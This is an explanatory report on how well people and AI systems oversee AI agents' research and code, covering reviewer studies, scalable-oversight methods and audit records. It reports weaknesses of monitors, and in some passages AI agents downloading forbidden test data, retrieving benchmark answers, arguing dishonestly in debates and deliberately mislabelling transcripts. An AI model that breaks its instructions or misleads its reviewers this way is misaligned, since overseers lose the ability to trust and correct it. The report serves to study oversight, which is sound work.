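
### An experiment with silent defects

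In each task the agent wrote one Python function. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on new examples or question the agent, but the code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The experimenters had determined the agent's output in advance. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch.

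One of the silent defects was in a function that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who reran the supplied example would see nothing wrong, but one who entered a charge and an equal refund would get a positive balance instead of zero.

The experiment produced usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
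|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants therefore noticed 32 of the 71 defects, a reviewer sensitivity of about 45%. The earlier calculations assumed 50% for an imperfect reviewer, slightly higher than this group's rate.

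Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. But often they reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. One participant explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Participants handed over 43 functions with the defect still in place, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so a company couldn't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

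Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked would work a little better. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But the ratings were informative mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person, because some people rate themselves higher than others do.

Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 on the others. Fixing the defect probably explains part of the gap, but on the successful tasks they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which would fit with careful reading.

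Fix rates varied widely around the average. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task and 8% in another. If reviewers noticed only 8% of the faults in the evaluation suite, the researcher's 80 clean audits would rule out only fault rates above about 46%. A company that measures sensitivity on easy faults could badly overestimate what its audits can detect.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

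Seeing the agent fail seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If it held up, it would matter a good deal, because a capable agent may produce many correct results between visible failures.

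The experimenters showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better checks and understood the results better, but they didn't check more often. They may have learned how to review, or they may have started looking for traps, as one participant said.

The experiment used small, low-stakes tasks from ordinary programming. A researcher reviewing her own agent's work knows the project and has more reason to care, but she also faces far more code. No participants reviewed code written by other people, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers miss more faults when an agent wrote the code.

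### Four reasons for missing a fault

Reviewers can miss faults because their attention fades over time, they stop looking too soon when faults are rare, they rely on a machine instead of looking for themselves, or they lack the skill to recognise a fault. Psychologists have studied all of these causes, which are easy to confuse, but no published experiment seems to have tested any of them on people reviewing AI research. The evidence comes from studies of radar, baggage screening, aviation and medicine.

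Norman Mackworth studied fading attention for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better over the rest of the two-hour session. Someone reading a long transcript might tire in the same way, although they can take a break and reread it, whereas each jump was over in a second. In the coding experiment, performance improved as the session went on.

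Even a fresh reviewer is more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

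If this applies to code review, sensitivity s depends on the fault rate p, whereas the audit formulas treat the two as independent. At an audit rate f of 2%, an agent produces 1 ÷ (fs) faults on average before the first catch. That would be about 54 faults at the sensitivity Wolfe and colleagues found for common targets and 71 at the sensitivity they found for rare ones. An agent with a lower fault rate would therefore produce more faults before a reviewer caught one. The coding experiment doesn't capture this effect because defects were common in it, appearing in four of its six tasks.

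Later research suggests that haste partly explains the effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct an answer they had just given, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Other researchers used more realistic baggage images and still found extra misses, even when people could correct themselves. Code reviewers normally have time to reconsider, so haste may affect them less than it affects baggage screeners.

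Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event, the gauges still showed it correctly. Students with the aid responded to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

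*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for an OpenAI researcher with sixteen agents running at once. The passing checks in the coding experiment may have had the same effect as the flight aid, because many participants took the absence of a warning as evidence that the code was right.

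More time and attention may not help reviewers who have lost their skills. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Operators who no longer control a process by hand lose practice, yet they must still take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge argued from experience in industry and did not test the claim herself.

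Some of the best evidence that relying on AI can make people worse at spotting problems themselves comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

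In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Bodkin and colleagues cite this result as a reason to test researchers' understanding. The study shows that people can produce working code without learning the skill, but it does not show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

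### Reading the agent's summary first

An agent normally ends its work with a summary of what it did, and most reviewers read this first. The summary can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

Reviewers miss problems partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant. An agent's summary is more persuasive than the wheel because it usually is relevant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision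 when they see it before forming their own.

A summary also affects what a reviewer checks. Suppose the agent working on the evaluation suite reports that it has replaced 120 long questions with shorter equivalents and that the scores agree to within a tenth of a point. The researcher will probably check whether the scores agree. They do, and she approves the change. But nothing in the summary would lead her to ask whether the shorter questions still test the reading of long documents, which is more important. If she had written down what would make a replacement unacceptable before reading the summary, she could have checked the summary against those criteria.

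In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Two participants inspected only the browser tab the agent opened and missed the manipulated alternatives in other tabs. Another participant, whose agent had already chosen a product, said, "I did not even see other ones."

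Reading the end of the transcript as well as the summary may not help much. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and its visible result typically came after a further two thirds of the run. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of those the AI annotator traced the problem to an earlier step. Their tasks differed slightly, since the annotator was looking for the origin of the error and the people for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Even so, a reviewer who works backwards from a bad result could easily stop before reaching the original error.

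The agents in most of these runs also ignored evidence of the error, and an agent that has ignored a warning is unlikely to mention it in a summary. This needn't be deception, since the agent may not have recognised the warning as important. A careful reader of the whole transcript could still find the evidence, but someone who read only the summary could not.

At Anthropic, the flagged transcripts that people read also come with an AI-written summary. The summary could anchor a safety reviewer in the same way, even though it comes from the monitoring process rather than the agent under review.

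### How software teams review agents' work

Reviewers at work develop shortcuts much like those in the experiment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers in the same study also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

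These developers also did much of their oversight before there was any code to review. They configured the agent's limits, worked out a plan with it and watched it while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers, and interviews can't establish how common a habit is, but these interviews are a reason not to treat comments on finished code as a measure of all oversight.

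Similar reports come from AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI developer acknowledging that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Neither remark indicates how many faults get through as a result.

The largest study of how review changes when output grows comes from a software company that is not an AI laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

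Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end of the period the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The added pull requests were larger than before. Human reviewers each handled about twice as many and increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did.

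Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that merged stayed flat, as did the share that developers later undid, and fixes after merging did not become more common. This is the best evidence against the view that overloaded reviewers must be letting through a lot of bad code.

Merge and revert rates are still indirect evidence. A merge depends on the reviewer's approval, so a reviewer who approved everything would have an excellent merge rate. A revert is more informative, but it happens only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Faults in changes from the last few months of the study had little time to be found.

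Revert rates can also stay flat while human review gets worse. The share of changes that still contain a fault after review is p × (1 − s), where p is the share of changes that are faulty and s is the share of faults that reviewers notice. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers notice 70% of the faults, 3% of changes get through with one. If agents then halve the fault rate to 5% while reviewers notice only 40% of faults, the result is still 3%. The product would be no worse, but the company would depend much more on its agents staying reliable. Automated reviewers could also have caught faults that people used to catch. He and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations from revert rates alone.

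### What falling comment rates show

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects by comparing code review at 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in common use, with code review from October 2025 to June 2026. They divided the number of comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of code by the number of lines in the changes that people had reviewed. By June 2026 this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI involvement and to 46% for other changes.

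This looks like a collapse in attention, but reviewers were also dealing with much larger changes. The paper's monthly figures make it possible to separate the two:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

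Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, whether or not AI was involved. Most of the fall in the headline rate came from changes getting larger. How worrying this is depends on what the extra lines contain. The count includes generated files and code copied from other projects. Generated test data may need only a glance, but new training code would need as much attention per line as before.

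The similarity of the last two columns also makes it hard to blame AI authorship itself. Either reviewers have changed how they treat all code, or much of the code in the middle column was written with AI that left no trace. The second explanation is quite possible, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when a tool left a marker. They call their figure of 17% of pull requests a minimum.

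Bodkin and colleagues' figures on whether anyone reviewed a change depend on how they are averaged. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of the AI-assisted changes and 79% of the others. These percentages count every change equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate them. When they instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the figures were 78.1% and 78.2%. In a typical contributor's project, AI-assisted changes were about as likely to be reviewed as others. The gap comes from projects that produce many changes with relatively few people. AI research may be heading that way, but most of these projects don't work like that today.

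The clearest decline in human review was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the period, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the fall came from new projects joining the sample. Bodkin and colleagues did not determine whether these accounts used AI.

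Comments are also an uncertain sign of attention. A reviewer may write nothing after reading a good change carefully, or write a great deal about a bad one. Authors may also have had an agent fix small problems before anyone else saw the code, leaving less to comment on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered received more comments on average than those from people, possibly because some of them involved more complex work. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI in the open-source projects it examined closed without any explicit review, and that those from contributors who did not own the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

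None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers missed, which Dissanayake and colleagues could do because they had put the defects there.

### Whether accountability helps

Bodkin and colleagues hope that audits will make people check more carefully, and they base this hope on *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996). In that study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had students and airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the aids were more likely to verify what the aids reported and made fewer errors.

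It is less clear that a company can make reviewers feel accountable by assigning them responsibility. The comparison was between people who reported feeling accountable and people who didn't, and the first group may have been more conscientious. In a 1998 follow-up with pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that telling the pilots they would have to account for their performance made no difference to their errors, while pilots who already felt accountable made fewer. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval may therefore do little by itself to reduce errors.

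Effort also solves only part of the problem. In the coding experiment, participants left the defect in place in 43 tasks, and in six of those they relied on the required checks alone. In 28 others they made extra checks that missed the relevant risk, and in five they had the evidence but misread it. Accountability would have to lead people to choose better checks as well as make more of them. A reviewer whose workload has doubled, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, may feel fully responsible and still not have time to review the work carefully.

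### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues take the strongest position on these questions. They argue that companies use human oversight as a safeguard while building agents in ways that undermine it. A user has to pursue her own goal, follow many rapid actions, and approve one request after another, until she stops reading what she approves. Over months or years, she practices the work less and becomes less able to judge it, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if companies train agents on users' feedback, careless approvals could teach future agents the wrong lessons.

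They want developers to build in pauses and design interfaces that help users follow what an agent is doing. They also think employers should rotate people out of oversight roles and make sure those people keep practising the underlying work.

The experiment with silent defects and the interviews with developers both support the claim that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee oversight. Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the position paper, though, so those two are not fully independent. But in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, even though some overlooked what it hadn't opened.

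There is much less evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time. If it had this effect, frequent users of agents should catch fewer defects than equally skilled occasional users. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such relationship, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate one. Their participants also improved between the two rounds, but we can learn little from a single session with feedback on results about years of work without that feedback. The colonoscopy study fits the claim better because it followed experienced professionals and measured what they could do without AI.

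Settling the question for AI research would require testing the same researchers repeatedly over a year or more, on work with known faults and without AI help. It would also require a comparison group who continued to do more of the research by hand, because the faults themselves may become harder to recognise as agents improve.

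## Using AI systems to review AI work

People can read only a small part of what agents produce, and they miss many of the faults in that part, so AI companies increasingly have other AI systems do the reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who said the staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read and use what the first one produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An AI reviewer can read every line of a transcript without getting tired, but it helps people keep oversight only if it finds faults that the working agent missed and a person can tell whether to believe it.

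### Too difficult to judge or too long to read

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, attributes it to limited time for evaluation and gives the example of a robot learning to clean an office. The user could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting the office for hours, but doesn't have time to do this as often as the robot needs feedback. The robot therefore has to learn from a quicker check, such as whether the user can see any dirt, and it may learn to hide the dirt.

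In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues considered the harder case of supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at ...", where more time might not help. To study this in advance, they used a design called sandwiching, in which experimenters choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers show whether they succeeded. In the paper's experiments, people who answered exam questions and questions about long texts with help from an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it.

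In delegated research, the volume of AI work and its difficulty can be separate problems for a reviewer. The researcher could judge any one of the 4,000 changes to her evaluation suite, but she doesn't have time to judge them all. She may read a one-page proof in an unfamiliar field in minutes and still be unable to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to such volumes. Most experiments on scalable oversight have used short questions with known answers.

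### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest way for AI to help is critique. A second AI system reads the work and describes possible faults, and a person checks whether each one is real. This is usually quicker than having the person search for faults unaided. It assumes that the critic detects and reports the faults, and that the person can tell real faults from invented ones.

Suppose that 40 of the 4,000 changes are faulty, and that a critic objects to 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. The researcher receives 36 correct criticisms and 198 mistaken ones. Checking 234 changes is much less work than reading 4,000, but about five in six criticisms are false alarms, and a researcher who keeps rejecting criticisms may start to reject them too quickly. She also has no reason to look at the four faulty changes that the critic passed.

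William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022). People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, so a critique that reported no flaws was weak evidence that a summary was sound.

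Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, but they caught only about as many real ones, so they did little to make up for what it missed.

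### Debate in front of a weaker judge

A single critic can mislead a person who has no second opinion. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The researcher could use a debate to find out whether the cheaper evaluation suite still tests the reading of long documents:

1. One system argues that it does, and the other that it doesn't.
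2. The first points out that the old and new suites give similar scores. The second cites a replacement question that a model can answer from the opening paragraph alone.
3. They respond to each other until they disagree about something small enough to check.
4. The researcher reads the disputed question and decides who is right.

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so both debaters would do best by telling the truth. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge who watches perfectly played debates can settle a much larger class of problems than one who can only check a proof directly. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that, in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest one couldn't find the mistake, despite knowing the argument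 was wrong. Debate also can't expose a fault that neither system notices.

Some early results with language models were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters had read and could quote from. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

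Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. When the consultant was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, judges did better with debate on every task. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. The results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was a weaker model.

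The first situation resembles that of a researcher who hasn't read a three-week transcript, so debate may help more with work that is too long than with work that is too difficult. However, these questions came with a right and a wrong answer for the debaters to defend. A researcher who didn't suspect that the suite had changed would not know to ask for a debate about it.

Researchers normally hear from one agent, so delegated research is more like consultancy. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. How much the agent influenced this result depends on how many people would have chosen the same option anyway.

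Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the judge falls behind, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees the other, including a debate and a search for a flaw deliberately hidden in code. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where the weaker side's chance of winning is

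1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

At a gap of 400 points, this comes to about 9%. Engels and colleagues then calculated whether a chain of overseers would do better, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervises an even stronger one. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chain succeeded only about 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games.

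These percentages apply to games against an opponent that is trying to win. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it, so a weaker reviewer may do better than in the games. But the percentages differ widely between games, so a method that works for debates about stories may not work as well for finding flaws in code.

### Layered summaries

Summaries more directly reduce the amount a person has to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A person could judge any summary by comparing it with the text it condensed, without reading the whole novel. The results were mostly sensible but matched the quality of human summaries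 for only about one book in 20.

A summariser that worked in groups of 20 would turn the 4,000 changes into 200 short summaries, then 10 longer ones, then a single page for the researcher. If something on that page worried her, she could trace it back to the original changes. But a fault would reach the page only if all three rounds of summarising kept it. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping it, she would have about a 73% chance of seeing it.

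Problems that build up gradually are harder to preserve in summaries. In the earlier example, 400 of the changes each raised one category's score by 0.05 points. Each group of 20 would contain two of them on average, and a summariser looking for serious faults would reasonably leave them out, so the layers above would have nothing to add up. If summarisers were instead told to report the total effect on each category, every group would show a rise of about 0.1 points, and the final page would show a rise of 20. Layered summaries can reveal drift that no single change would, but only if somebody has decided in advance what each layer should total.

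In a post on its Alignment Science Blog about monitoring how customers use its models, Anthropic gave similar reasons for using summaries. A classifier that scores each conversation can miss behaviour that is harmful only in aggregate, such as a click farm, and it tends to find only the kinds of harm it was trained to find. Anthropic therefore adapted earlier methods of recursive summarisation to help people decide what to examine.

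Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. This may be true of debate, but the claim is too strong if recursive summarisation counts as such a protocol, because Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents includes a recursive summarisation step before human review. There is no public evidence of how well this step works.

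### When reviewers share their errors

All of these methods add a second AI system to the one that did the work, and companies often add a third or fourth. Each added system helps less if it misses the same faults as the others.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss q² of them. With q = 10%, this is 1%. To allow for shared errors, let P be the probability that both miss the same fault and ρ the correlation between their misses. The covariance of the misses is P − q², and each reviewer's misses have a variance of q(1 − q). Correlation is covariance divided by variance when the two variances are equal, so

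ρ = (P − q²) ÷ (q(1 − q))

and therefore

P = q² + ρ·q(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (q = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), then P is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Both reviewers therefore miss 5.5% of faults, compared with 1% if they were independent. When the first reviewer misses a fault, the second has a 55% chance of missing it too.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may help very little. A correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' misses could arise if none of the reviewers could recognise about 5.3% of faults, and each independently missed 5% of the rest. A third reviewer would lower the share of faults that all reviewers miss from 5.5% to just under 5.3%, and a hundred more would make no noticeable difference.

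A less accurate reviewer with different weaknesses can be as useful as a second AI system that catches 90% of faults. If the first AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, an independent reviewer who misses 55% would also bring the total missed down to 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5%. The programmers in the experiment with silent defects missed about 55%, so they would be this useful if their misses really were independent of the first AI reviewer's. They would lose much of this advantage by reading the AI's verdict first, because it could anchor their own.

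The same calculation applies when an agent checks its own work before handing it over. The remaining faults are the ones it failed to detect, and a reviewer built on the same model is likely to find them unusually hard to detect too. A company that tested this reviewer on randomly chosen faults might measure a sensitivity of 90% and never notice that it was only 45% for the faults agents leave behind.

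Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would give the same answer about 81% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

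Using a model from another company to review AI work may reduce shared errors but doesn't remove them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

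Both studies relied largely on test questions with fixed answers. Neither measured whether an AI reviewer misses the flaws that another AI introduces into a research project, so the correlation of 0.5 in the example is only an illustration. To measure the actual correlation, a company would have to give several reviewers the same work with known flaws and count how often they missed the same ones.

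An AI reviewer can also deliberately ignore a fault. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Adding more copies of a reviewer with such a motive could fail because the copies would share the motive, just as they might share a blind spot, although the two problems would need different remedies.

### What the reviewer gets to see

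Even a reviewer with no blind spots can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the material it receives. If an agent tries 20 equally good versions of a method and reports only the best score, that score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations too high. The resulting paper can look exactly like one from someone who tried a single version and got lucky.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two AI systems that carry out research projects and write them up. They looked for poorly chosen benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misuse of metrics and selection of results after the fact. Reviewers with the logs and code detected these faults much more reliably than reviewers with only the finished paper.

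*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a research system of the same name, reports an experiment that showed a larger difference. The system saves a checkpoint of every action, with its code, data and a written account of the findings. Separate audit agents can search these checkpoints, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

The team took 50 claims from a finished project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An audit agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the full research record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

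F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor finds with the share of its flagged claims that were in fact altered. Of the 50 claims, 25 were altered. An auditor that found 24 of them and wrongly flagged one other claim would score 0.96, and one that flagged all 50 would score 0.67. The score of 0.268 is therefore worse than flagging every claim, and it means that the auditor found at most about seven of the altered ones. A false number in a report usually looks as plausible as a true one, and the auditor seems to have accepted most of the false ones.

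The record also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues repeated the test with projects by two other systems. One system's records were notebooks, and the other's were a folder of logs, code and results. Auditors detected fewer of the altered claims in these projects. One altered report gave the share of stars with a certain kind of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file for the true figure. Another report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed the omission.

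Queen and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment measured only whether a report matched its record. The correct figure was always somewhere in the record, because the team changed the claims after the research was finished. If the agent had made a mistake in the analysis, the report and the record would have agreed, and an auditor would have needed to recognise that the method was wrong to catch it. The team also built the system that did best, so an independent replication would be useful.

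The experimenters then tested two groups of four human reviewers. Both groups had an hour to find errors planted in a paper written from one of the system's projects. One group had the paper and the code, while the other also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
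| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The people with the audit agent found 14 times as many inserted errors, but the groups were tiny. The people with the agent also had a richer record, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of having an AI system to search it. People with the record but no audit agent might not have got far in an hour, since these projects can produce tens of thousands of lines of code.

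One participant also used the record to correct the audit agent. The agent had reported a numerical error, and the participant pointed to a figure in the paper that seemed to contradict the agent's claim. The agent then distinguished the two quantities involved and withdrew the claim. Without the evidence, the participant would have had to trust the agent that the error was real.

### Checking automated safety research

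A good record matters most when AI agents do research on AI safety, because their results may influence how companies train and monitor later agents. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, a high score on the rubric wasn't enough to show that the agents had solved the problem.

Suppose agents have to remove a harmful behaviour that a model shows on 10% of prompts of a certain kind. They try 50 remedies and test each on 20 such prompts. If a remedy is useless, there is still a 0.9^20 ≈ 12% chance that the model shows no harmful behaviour in the test. So if all 50 remedies are useless, about six will look perfect. Someone who saw only the best result would conclude that the agents had succeeded.

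A second test on 100 new prompts would expose nearly all of the false successes, provided that the agents hadn't used those prompts to choose a remedy, which is hard to guarantee. In an early version of another DiscoveryAgent project, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. This wasn't apparent from the good result alone, but an audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team returned to the last checkpoint before it, tightened the restrictions and reran the rest of the project. They also had to exclude a competing system from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

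Checking a result in a new setting gives better evidence. Queen and colleagues did this for a model that identifies nearby galaxies. They built a separate sample from the same surveys and retrained the agent's chosen designs on it. The best design still beat an existing classifier, and the ranking didn't change when the team removed galaxies that were also in the original data. Astronomers can do this because they have reliable distance measurements to compare with a model's predictions.

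Safety researchers often have no equally reliable measurement. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. If an evaluation can't identify a model known to be misaligned, a good score after an agent's remedy doesn't show that the remedy worked. Agents also generate some of the data and test environments for these evaluations and help analyse the findings, so one model's blind spot could affect the remedy, the test and the interpretation of the result.

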